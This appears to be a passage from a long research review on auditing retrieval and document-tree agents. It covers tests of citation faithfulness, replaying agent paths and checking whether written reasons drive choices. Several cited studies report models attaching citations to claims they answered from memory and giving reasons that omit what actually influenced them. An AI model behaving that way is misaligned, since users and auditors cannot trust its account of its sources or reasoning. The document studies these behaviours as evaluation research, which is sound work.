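| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

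The design guaranteed a control rate of zero here. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and because Khan and Bhuyan had turned off random sampling, the model repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage. The control therefore can't explain why these rates are so far below 57%. The two studies differ in the model, the choice of words, the citation format and the scoring, any of which could explain the gap.

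Khan and Bhuyan summarise the first three rows, which all use Wikipedia, as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. The rows total 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. That is the share of citations that planted words could move, not the share that were unfaithful to begin with. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the study can't show which difference lowered RAGTruth's rate. Either way, a rate from one set of documents may be badly wrong for another.

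The control made the biggest difference for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the new answer, the raw rate was 79% to 90%, but the control rate was 100% because they had selected passages that the answer already cited. Planting the words had therefore reduced citations of these passages by 10 to 21 percentage points. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had planted, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for similar passages isn't necessarily an artefact of this kind, because they looked for citations attached to the planted phrase.

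The control for random passages had to be measured because swapping in a passage from another question changes the prompt even without planted words. The models cited the new passage in only 17 of 7,625 control cases (0.2%).

### Agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents mainly for final answers that matched a reference answer. It also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search, but it didn't reward any of the agents for citing the right passage.

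The agents' citations were about as easy to move as the original model's. On Natural Questions, the agents' rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% before the extra training. Across twelve comparisons (three agents on four sets of questions), the only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the original model, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%.

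The study was large enough to detect most changes of about seven points or more. But starting rates on the Wikipedia questions were only 9% to 15%, so training could have cut the rate almost in half without the study detecting it. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The RAGTruth results are more precise and rule out an improvement of more than about 0.7 points for any agent, though there was little room for improvement on those questions.

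The test conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents, which normally run their own searches. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that only the citing behaviour could differ. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results are good evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably improve citations, but weaker evidence about how these agents cite when they choose their own documents.

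### What a moved citation can prove

A planted-text test shows that a citation follows matching words, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. In the Batman example, the model could have read Heath Ledger's name in passage 1, written its sentence, and then cited passage 4 because the wording matched more closely. The answer would have relied on the retrieved text even though the citation was wrong. Conversely, a model that answered from memory would pass the test if it cited passage 1 both times.

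Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so the model may cite it because it was instructed to answer from the passages. This is fairly plausible in their example, where the altered passage mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". They have not checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often this interpretation fits.

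The altered-fact test is better at showing where an answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used it in *Cited but Unused* on six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced a date or other number with a false one in all the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they classified the claim as coming from memory. For example, when the passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

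Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory by this definition. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages. This is more direct evidence that models cite sources for answers they already had.

The rates depend on how the researchers altered the numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model that rejects an absurd date may be using good judgement, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate. An early version of the experiment also left the true numbers in the passages' titles. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2% at the standard setting. Headings in a document tree could also reveal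 the original number.

The experiment also shows how often a model answers from the text even when it already had an answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those (87%).

Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic checks for support could not distinguish claims that came from memory from other claims. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. But in this experiment the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, so the checking programs missed a visible conflict. Someone who opened the cited passage would have seen 1866. In ordinary use, the passage would contain 1037, matching the model's answer, and there would be no conflict.

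### Looking inside one model

Another approach is to examine the calculations that lead a model to write a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with activation patching. Activations are the numbers a model calculates for each word in each of its layers, and patching copies some of them from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

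They gave the model a one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and a question it answered. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. Each question also had a second run with a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. After the answer "Kampala", the model had to choose between an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured how strongly it preferred the bracket and calculated

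score = (patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor. If copying one set of activations into the distractor run raises the preference to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so copying them restored half of the difference.

Copying activations from the relevant run into the distractor run tests whether they are enough to restore the citation, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are needed for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions can give very different results, just as keep-only and removal tests can.

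The question was identical in both runs, but patching the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks Uganda as a name that already appeared in the document, and that this mark later makes a citation more likely. They had expected the activations at the answer word to be crucial if the model cited a document because it had used that document, but those activations were not among the most decisive.

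Many parts of the model contribute to the decision to cite. Disrupting a single attention head removed more than 60% of the preference for citing in some cases, while restoring one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the relevant parts by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. This suggests that a model's citations can change without its answers changing much.

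It doesn't show that the answers came from memory, though, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced them. Matching names is also a sensible way to judge whether a one-sentence document is relevant. A distractor about Uganda's currency would have been a stricter test of whether a matching name is enough for the model to cite a document.

The study covers one small model, and the patching used only prompts with a single document and the same sentence structure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that patching results can depend on how researchers measure the effect and alter the input. Van Dort and Heuss also strengthened the same parts on 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents each. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative improvement, but the model still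 almost always failed.

If larger models also rely on matching names, this could affect navigation as well as citation, because summaries often contain many names. Gupta and colleagues, for example, prompt the model that writes LATTICE's summaries to include all key entities. An agent that already has a name in mind could choose a branch because its summary contains that name.

### Searching for an expected answer

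The closest evidence on navigation comes from agents that search collections of web pages. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) analyzes where these agents get the ideas for their searches. In more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

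The researchers also removed every document that supported the correct answer but let the agents keep searching. Without search tools, six models correctly answered an average of 26.1% of questions in at least one of four attempts. With search but no supporting documents, the average fell to 6.2%. The researchers interpret these results as evidence that agents guess from memory and use search to confirm the guess.

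However, an agent committed to its first guess would have kept it when the search failed. These agents usually gave up answers they could have produced without searching. They may have needed a document to confirm an answer before giving it, even if the answer came from memory.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) supports the view that documents matter to an agent's answer. On 366 questions where some agents found the listed evidence and others did not, those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. According to the paper, prior knowledge may still have helped the successful agents choose their queries. A test that removes the document could therefore overstate how much such an agent learned from it.

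In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested more directly whether an expected answer affects what an agent reads. They created collections of short documents about fictional people and events, so the models could not already know the answers. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The table shows how many percentage points this suggestion took off three measures for four of the models.

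| Model | Search returned evidence for the right answer | Agent opened such evidence | Agent answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect, so an auditor can't assume that one model's result applies to another. The Haiku results also show that an expectation can affect the answer without noticeably changing what the agent opens.

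Part of the effect on searching may come from the search tool, which matched keywords, so an agent that included the suggested name in its query would get documents containing that name. An agent choosing between summaries doesn't send keywords, though it may look for the name in them. The agents may also have trusted the user. When Xiao and Yu asked the agents to state their own initial guess, which is closer to post-rationalisation, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

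### Planting text in a tree

No published study appears to have added an answer's words to a document tree to see whether the agent's path changes. The test would be easiest to adapt for a system such as RIT-RAG, in which the model lists the sections it used. An auditor can add words from the answer to a section that the agent read but did not list, then run the answer call again.

In MemWalker, the agent sees a leaf's text only after choosing the leaf from a summary. Words planted in a leaf can therefore affect whether the agent stops there, but not whether it opens the leaf. Chen and colleagues' example would suit this test. The agent opened leaf 2, about Ro and the Oan, and rejected it before finding the answer in leaf 3. An auditor could add "over-complicated marriage" from option A to leaf 2 and repeat the call in which the agent rejected it. If the model now stopped and chose option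 A, the display would highlight the passage about the Oan.

The auditor should then repeat the test with words from option B, which is about the strength of the Martians' arms. If the model stops for option A's words but not option B's, it may already have favoured option A because of its memory, the carried text or the wording of the options. If it stops for both, it is probably accepting any text that matches an option.

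The auditor has to change a summary to test the agent's choice of branch. Suppose the agent goes straight to "Termination" and answers "ninety days". The auditor adds "ninety days' notice" to the summary of "Parking" and runs the agent again from the root. The agent could now reasonably open "Parking", since the question is about notice and a summary is supposed to describe the text below it. The auditor therefore needs two more versions of the summary, one with "sixty days' notice" and one with an irrelevant phrase of similar length, to find out whether the agent was looking for ninety days in particular.

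Suppose that, over 100 questions, the agent opens the altered branch 30 times when its summary contains the right answer, 22 times when it contains a plausible wrong answer, and 4 times when it contains an irrelevant phrase. The agent opens the branch 18 more times for the wrong answer than for the irrelevant phrase because the wrong answer looks relevant to the question. It opens the branch 8 more times for the right answer than for the wrong one, which may be because the model already had the right answer. A hundred questions may be too few to rule out chance as the cause of this 8-visit gap. If memory is the cause, the gap should be larger for questions that the model can answer without the document.

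The auditor should choose a branch that the agent didn't open in the original run, to avoid the kind of artefact Khan and Bhuyan found. Repeating the original run several times will show how often the agent opens "Parking" anyway.

Whether the agent sees the planted words depends on the system. In one mode of VistaTree, Cheng and colleagues show the agent every leaf's summary at once, so it sees the words wherever they are. In the other mode, it sees them only if it reaches the node above that leaf. *Rethinking Document Indexing for LLM-based Analysis* (2026) describes a tree in which the model reads only short descriptors of the nodes below. A planted phrase would make up more of a short descriptor than of a long summary, so rates from the two kinds of tree would not be directly comparable.

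For each run, the auditor should record which branches the agent opened, which passage it highlighted and what it answered. If the agent opens "Parking", finds nothing useful and goes back to clause 14, it has wasted a step but still highlighted the right clause. The failure is more serious if the agent still answers "ninety days" but now highlights a passage about parking.

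## Replaying the path with a step changed

A test of the answer call can miss text that mattered only because it sent the agent to the right place. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a search agent that had to name the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returned a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. The agent put her name in its next query, which found a passage that did.

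Removing the first passage from the answer call might change nothing, because the agent already has the second. Removing it during the search could leave the agent with no name to look up. Similarly, in a document tree, the agent may find clause 14 because it read a summary of "Termination", even though that summary gives no notice period.

To detect this, the auditor needs a replay, which runs the agent again from a chosen step after one change, with the earlier steps held fixed. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, distinguishes two effects of changing a step:

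total effect = change in the outcome when the agent makes its later choices again

direct effect = change in the outcome when its later choices stay as they were

The total effect of a change minus its direct effect is the effect that came through the path. Suppose an agent answers "ninety days" in 90% of unchanged replays, and the auditor makes the summary of "Termination" vaguer. If the vaguer summary appears only in the saved answer prompt, the share falls to 88%, a direct effect of 2 points. If it appears at the root and the agent navigates from there, the share falls to 50%, a total effect of 40 points. The other 38 points came from the agent taking a different path.

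Testing a direct effect can produce a run that would hardly ever happen. In this example, the test deletes the first passage, which names Lingle, but keeps the second query, which searches for that name. An agent that had not read the name would be unlikely to search for it. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how plausible the later steps remain after the change.

### What *Bridge Evidence* measured

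Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran the largest replay study of this kind, on a search agent without a document tree. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was given 1,000 HotpotQA questions and could search Wikipedia up to four times for each, seeing at most ten paragraphs per search. They deleted each paragraph the agent had read, one at a time, from that search's results and replayed the rest of the run. They excluded single-turn runs, which had no later step to affect, leaving 23,322 deletions.

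Each deletion received a score with three parts. The first is the fall in answer quality, measured by overlap with the correct answer. The second is the fall in how highly the next query ranked the supporting documents. The third is the number of extra turns the agent needed. Positive values mean that the paragraph had helped. The researchers rescaled each part by its observed range and added the results:

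score = (Δanswer + 1)/2 + (Δquery + 1)/2 + (Δturns + 2)/5

If a deletion changes nothing, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. A higher score means the agent did worse without the paragraph, and a lower score means it did better.

For comparison, they gave a model the question with one paragraph and no search history, and checked whether its answer was better than the one it gave from memory.

| | Replay score above 1.4 | Replay score of 1.4 or less |
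|---|---|---|
| Paragraph helped on its own | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Paragraph did not help on its own | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the 8,331 paragraphs bridge documents. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, on a scale from −1 to 1. They conclude that a document's usefulness on its own barely predicts whether an agent needs it.

### How much of the effect could be noise

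The 35.7% isn't separate evidence for that conclusion, as the researchers acknowledge. Only 3.3% of paragraphs helped on their own, and 36.85% scored above 1.4. If the two measures were unrelated, the share of bridge documents would be

(1 − 0.033) × 0.3685 = 35.6%

The researchers consider a second comparison stronger. It replaced the stand-alone test with the scores of two search programs and gave 27.2% bridge documents. But the same calculation applied to those results predicts 27.1%, and both comparisons use the same replay scores, so any noise in the replays affects both.

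A correlation near zero can mean that two quantities are unrelated, or that at least one measurement is mostly noise. If only a tenth of the variation in each measure were real, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.05. The stand-alone test is weak, since the model's average answer score was 0.017 out of 1 with a paragraph and 0.012 without one.

The replay scores also look noisy. The median effect was zero on all three parts. The mean score was 1.391, just below the zero-effect point, so deletions helped about as much as they hurt. On average, answers and next queries were slightly better after a deletion. The only sign that the deleted paragraphs had been useful was an average increase of 0.13 turns. One extra turn with the same answer can raise a score to 1.6, as much as a 0.4 drop in answer quality would.

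These results could come from a mixture of helpful and distracting paragraphs, or from small changes to the prompt that pushed the agent onto different paths at random. Replaying runs unchanged, or deleting text that should not matter, would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports neither test. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used identical hardware. They accept that some randomness remains but don't expect it to affect their overall conclusions.

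Temperature zero doesn't remove the sensitivity to irrelevant edits that Jain and Vedam found in a much simpler system, and an agent that searches several times has more chances to diverge. It is also hard to believe that questions built from two articles each needed more than a third of the paragraphs. If deleting an irrelevant paragraph produced a score above 1.4 in 30% of replays, only about 7 of the 37 percentage points would be due to what the paragraphs said; if the rate were 5%, about 32 would be. Without that rate, the true share could be almost anything up to 37%.

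The study used HotpotQA, which lists the supporting articles for each question, so the researchers could narrow this down by comparing scores for paragraphs from listed and unlisted articles. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

Even the Lingle passage may not have been essential. In a later discussion of the same question, the researchers say the agent read at the first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. If both passages came from that step's search, deleting one would have left her name and party in the other. A passage can still matter by directing a search, but this study doesn't establish how often that happens.

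In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test corrections to failed runs by agents that carry out office tasks such as refunds. They restore the state before a chosen step, substitute a new action and let the agent continue five times. As a placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action, then subtract its success rate from the correction's. When they replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, although every recorded run had failed. Without the subtraction, a correction that did nothing would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

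A placebo can also show that a changed step did harm. In one run that had already failed, a proposed refund led to no successes in five attempts. That looks like no effect until it is compared with the original action, which led to three successes when replayed. Canale and Soulis also discarded runs whose outcome was unstable when restarted, keeping 103 of 143. An auditor who does this should report how many questions they dropped, because users will ask unstable questions too.

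### Better evidence that passages redirect a search

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also checked whether names from the paragraphs appeared in the agent's next query. They used the original runs for this, so replay noise can't affect the results. Across 227,139 observations, names that were more common in supporting documents than in others appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in other documents. When a single word of a name was enough to count as a match, the rates were 14.4% and 8.2%.

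This fits the Lingle example, but it doesn't show that the agent got the names from the paragraphs. Many of them could already have been in the question, and the paper doesn't describe excluding those. The link to bridge documents is weaker still. Across all names, those in bridge documents appeared in the next query 3.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% for names in paragraphs classed as useless. The researchers used a stricter cut-off of 1.6 for this comparison, and they don't claim that the influential names come from bridge documents.

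*Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) reports a smaller but better controlled test. It replaced the passage that an agent's program had selected from a document with a passage from the same document that contained verified evidence. The original and altered runs then both continued freely. In the 30 cases classed as complete omissions, the replacement raised success from 63.3% to 80.0% and cut the average number of later searches from 10.73 to 3.87. Eleven of these cases came from a second set of questions. In those, the replacement cut later searches from 10.18 to 5.64 on average but left the success rate unchanged at 72.7%.

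### How much paths vary without any change

An auditor has to know how often an agent's path changes when no step has been altered. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, at a temperature of 0.7. The average number of different action sequences per question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, compared with only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

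In a smaller test at temperature zero, with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude and Gemini 3 Pro always repeated their sequence, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama 2.3. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero that began with the same 93 tokens but then adopted different strategies, and only one succeeded. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes such differences partly to how shared servers group requests. He found that a local model repeated its runs exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

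Stable paths tend to go with correct answers. In Mehta's study, agents correctly answered questions with at most two sequences 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% for questions with four or more. Much of this gap exists because harder questions produce more varied paths. Between 5.5% and 10% of questions had stable paths and a wrong majority answer, so a path that repeats every time doesn't prove that the agent read the right text.

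An auditor should compare paths by the nodes the agent opened. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the sequence of tools an agent uses from the arguments it gives them, and predicts that the tool sequence will be much more consistent. In a tree reader, nearly every step may use the same tool to open a node, so two runs could have the same tool sequence while reading different parts of a lease.

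Shah also points out that when an auditor replays a run from an early step, the agent makes every later choice again, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to affect the result. Unchanged replays must therefore start at the same step as the altered ones. Shah's solution is to find the latest step at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome, which is the point where the run became committed to that outcome. In an artificial example, Mahale found that this rule identified the step that carried out a decision, while his own measure usually identified the earlier retrieval that led to the decision. The two disagreed on 52 of 60 runs because they measure different things.

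An auditor who controls the model can run the altered and unaltered replays with the same random numbers, which removes most chance differences. Mahale proves that even then, an effect of exactly zero doesn't show that a step was irrelevant, because the step's direct effect and its effect through later steps can cancel out.

### Order matters more while the agent is searching

Xiao and Yu, whose fictional documents appeared in the previous section, also tested the order of search results. The first page contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. When the document supporting the wrong answer came before the one supporting the right answer, the ten models adopted the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points, although missing responses made the result for one model unreliable. When the models received all the evidence in full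 without searching, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

For some models, the order of the documents mattered because it determined what they read. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong answer in those runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. But MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the right document. The agents could make only three calls, and most documents were under 20 words long, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a document tree.

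Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, found that the order of documents had a small effect on which ones the model cited when it wrote its answer. In searches by a GPT-5.4 agent, the answer cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a results list and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. They then kept the searches fixed, swapped the positions of two documents that supported the same fact, and had the model rewrite only the answer. Moving a document up raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main test and had no effect in a second test. Most of the original gap probably arose because search programs put better documents first. In repeated runs with nothing changed, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a document differed.

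Together, these studies suggest that an auditor should look for order effects mainly in the navigation steps. The evidence from trees is less direct. Gupta and colleagues found that a node's score in LATTICE depends on which other nodes appear beside it, but they did not test order alone.

### Four changes to try on a tree

To test a navigation step, the auditor saves the state before it, makes one change and lets the agent continue. The table is for cases where replays with no change usually give the original path and answer.

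| Change | New path, same answer | Same path, new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the children of a node | The order influenced the route, but the answer didn't depend on that route | The new order probably affected the answer call through carried text |
| Reword a summary without changing its facts | The choice of branch depended on wording, and the agent could get the answer another way | The answer call probably used the summary, even if the display highlights only a leaf |
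| Hide the branch the agent chose | The agent didn't need that branch, because the answer was also available elsewhere | Impossible, because the old path is gone; a new path with a new answer suggests that the run needed the branch |
| Start the agent at another leaf | The answer didn't depend on the original route, and may not have depended on the original leaf | If the agent returns to the original leaf but answers differently, the detour probably affected the answer |

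Reordering the summaries needs the least preparation. MemWalker numbers them from 0, so the auditor should renumber them after moving them. If a node has five children, five replays can put the chosen summary in each position once. If the agent opens "Termination" wherever it appears, the summary's position didn't determine the choice.

Rewording requires more care, because a paraphrase can add or remove a clue. The auditor should have someone check that the facts are unchanged, and should also reword a summary the agent passed over, as a control. If the program carries summaries forward into the answer call, a second replay can use the new wording for navigation and restore the old wording for the answer. This separates the rewording's effect on the route from its direct effect on the answer.

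Hiding a branch also requires removing any mention of it from the summaries above it. Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem with LATTICE on three test collections that exclude thousands of documents for each question. The summaries still described the excluded documents, which misled the search. In a lease, a root summary that mentions early termination could send the agent looking for the hidden section. The placebo is to hide a branch that the agent never opened, but this can also change the path because the remaining summaries now have different neighbours.

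An auditor who starts the agent at another leaf has to decide what carried text to give it. The most realistic choice is the text the program would have supplied if the agent had navigated there. If the agent starts at a leaf about parking and immediately answers "ninety days", the answer probably came from the carried text or the model's memory. If it turns back and finds clause 14, the original route was unnecessary, but the clause may still have been essential. A removal test on the new run's answer call can check whether it was.

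The auditor should count path changes and answer changes separately, then subtract the rates seen in unchanged replays. Suppose that, over 100 questions, unchanged replays give a new path for 20 and a new answer for 8, while reordering gives a new path for 45 and a new answer for 10. Reordering then accounts for about 25 path changes but only 2 answer changes, too few to distinguish from chance. The system's answers would be fairly stable, but a user who took the path as the reason for an answer would often be misled, because the path often depends on the tree's layout.

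### What rejected branches contribute

Chen and colleagues report MemWalker's recovery rate, which is how often runs that turned back from a node still ended with a correct answer.

| Documents | Runs that turned back | Correct among those runs | Correct among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY stories | 15.0% | 70.0% | 67.4% |
| Film and television scripts | 18.6% | 59.6% | 67.3% |
| Government reports | 18.8% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

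Turning back clearly did not mean that a run would fail. The high recovery rate for government reports is based on only about 19 runs, if the percentages refer to the full set of 101 questions, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 91%. A run counts as recovered if it turned back and its answer was correct, even if the agent never found the right passage and the answer came from the model's memory or, for the stories, a lucky guess among four options.

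The table also can't show whether the rejected branch helped. Visiting the wrong leaf may have ruled out an alternative, added something to the text the model carried forward, or only used up a step. Chen and colleagues sampled the model's choices at random, and they don't report how often the same question led to the same visit to a wrong leaf.

Xiao and Yu's experiments suggest that an unproductive search can harm an agent's later search. They gave agents a record of ten earlier steps that had followed a dead end and measured how often they switched to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in all runs without a record, in 87% with a neutral record of similar length, and in 23.5% with the dead-end record, so most of the drop came from the record's content. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often with the dead-end record than with the neutral one, and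 MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference. These records were much longer than a typical MemWalker detour.

The same comparison would work for the question about Ro, where the agent rejected leaf 2 before answering from leaf 3. The auditor can start the agent at leaf 3 with only the summary of node 7 as carried text. If the agent still chooses option A, the answer did not require the visit to leaf 2, although the displayed path should still include that visit because the agent opened the leaf. If the answer changes, the auditor can send the agent through an unrelated leaf of similar length before leaf 3. If the agent chooses option A after visiting leaf 2 but not after visiting the unrelated leaf, the answer relied on something in leaf 2, even though the agent had rejected that passage.

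## Whether the stated reasons produced the choices

Most navigating agents explain each move in a sentence or two before making it. At the root of the lease, for example, the agent might write that "Termination" probably covers notice periods, and then open that section. The replays in the previous section changed what the agent read. To test whether the written reason affected the choice, an auditor has to change the reason and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

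A language model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. MemWalker's prompts ask for the reason before the number of the chosen summary, so the reason can influence the number. If a system asked for the number first, the reason might still describe the choice accurately, but it could not have produced the choice.

### What MemWalker gained from written reasons

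Chen and colleagues tested three language models with and without the instruction to write a reason before choosing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Language model | Stories, with / without reasons | Scripts, with / without | Government reports, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 39.6 / 48.1 | 20.9 / 25.8 | 15.8 / 21.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 52.0 / 59.9 | 55.6 / 58.5 | 41.6 / 42.6 |
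| Stable Beluga 2 70B | 67.4 / 66.8 | 67.3 / 64.1 | 59.4 / 52.5 |

Both Llama models did better without stating reasons on every set of documents, while Stable Beluga 2, the strongest of the three, did better with them. Chen and colleagues conclude that stating reasons helps a model navigate only if its reasoning ability is above some threshold. But with reasons, Stable Beluga 2 correctly answered only 1 more story question out of 187, 10 more script questions out of 306 and 7 more report questions out of 101. The model's replies were sampled at random, and the paper gives only totals, so even the proportionally largest gap, 7 out of 101, could be due to chance.

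Formatting problems probably caused part of Llama's drop in score. On the stories, the program could read 97.4% of the 13B model's replies when the model gave only an action, but 73.2% when it also had to write a reason. A run ends after repeated unreadable replies. Formatting can't explain the whole drop, because on the scripts the program could read 99.5% of the 70B Llama's replies with reasons, and the model still scored 2.9 points lower than it did without reasons.

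It is also unclear whether the researchers removed every request for reasoning. The line they describe deleting, which begins "First provide reasoning", appears in the triage prompt. The leaf prompt has a separate request, so the model may still have written a reason before its final answer.

Even a large gain in accuracy would show only that writing reasons helps the model choose, not that the reasons are true. Writing a comparison gives the model more steps of computation before it picks a number, and makes it restate the question and the summaries. This could improve its choice even if it names the wrong feature of the summary as its reason. A true reason also need not improve accuracy. An agent might correctly report that it opened "Termination" because the summary mentions notice, even if it would have opened the same section without being asked for a reason.

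### Editing the reason at one step

A stated reason produced a choice only if the choice depended on the reason and the reason describes what led the model to write that reason. For instance, an agent that favours the first summary in a list may write a reason for opening it and then follow that reason. Changing the reason would change the choice, but the reason doesn't mention that the summary's position influenced the agent.

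Two papers from 2023 introduced most of the tests for these two parts, using models that answered questions without navigating anything. Lanham and colleagues edited a model's written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Turpin and colleagues added cues that pushed the model towards a particular answer and checked whether its reasoning mentioned them. An auditor can adapt both tests to the step where the agent chose "Termination".

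| Test | What the auditor does | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reason short | Supplies only its opening words, or none, and asks for the number | If the agent still chooses "Termination", it didn't need the rest of the reason |
| Insert an error | Changes "covers notice periods" to "covers unpaid rent" | If the agent still chooses "Termination", the choice didn't depend on that statement |
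| Swap in another reason | Supplies a reason for opening "Parking" | If the agent opens "Parking", the choice follows the written reason |
| Add an irrelevant cue | Adds "most viewed section" to the summary of "Parking" and lets the agent write a new reason | If the agent switches because of the cue but doesn't mention it, the reason is incomplete |

To edit a reason, the auditor places the altered text at the start of the model's reply and lets the model write only the number. Some commercial services don't allow this. Pasting the reason into the prompt is a weaker substitute, because the model may treat it as someone else's opinion. Many current models reason at length before writing anything the user sees, and some services don't return that text. An auditor who can edit only the displayed reason leaves the earlier reasoning in place, and the model may have made its choice there.

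Where to cut a reason depends on how the model wrote it. MemWalker's first reason in the story about Ro begins "Summary 0 is most likely to contain information" about his change of mind. It then explains that the summary mentions his dealings with people from Earth. The prompt had asked the model to compare the summaries before deciding, but the model named its choice first. The explanation may be accurate, but it came too late to influence the words "Summary 0". If the auditor cut this reason in half, the remaining text would still name Summary 0, and the model would probably give the same number.

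The auditor should therefore include a run with no reason. Suppose the agent makes 100 choices at the root, then repeats 95 of them when given the full reason again and 88 when given no reason. The reasons then made a difference to about 7 choices. For the other edits, the control is to reword the reason without changing its meaning.

A stated reason contains both grounds and a conclusion, so an auditor who inserts an error needs to test them separately. If the auditor changes the grounds to "covers unpaid rent" but leaves "so I will open Termination" at the end, the model may copy the conclusion. Changing the grounds in one run and the conclusion in another shows which one affects the model's choice. If only the conclusion does, the grounds had no detectable effect.

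### What happened when researchers swapped reasons

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a swap test on agents that handle files. In one version of each case, the agent's history showed that a file was locked, and in the other, that it was unlocked. The model wrote its own reasoning for each version, which the researchers then swapped without changing the histories.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the unlocked file in 41 of 104 pairs with its own reasoning, and the locked file in 41 with the swapped reasoning. With swapped reasoning, both models therefore moved the locked file about as often as they had moved the unlocked one, although the history in the same prompt contradicted that reasoning.

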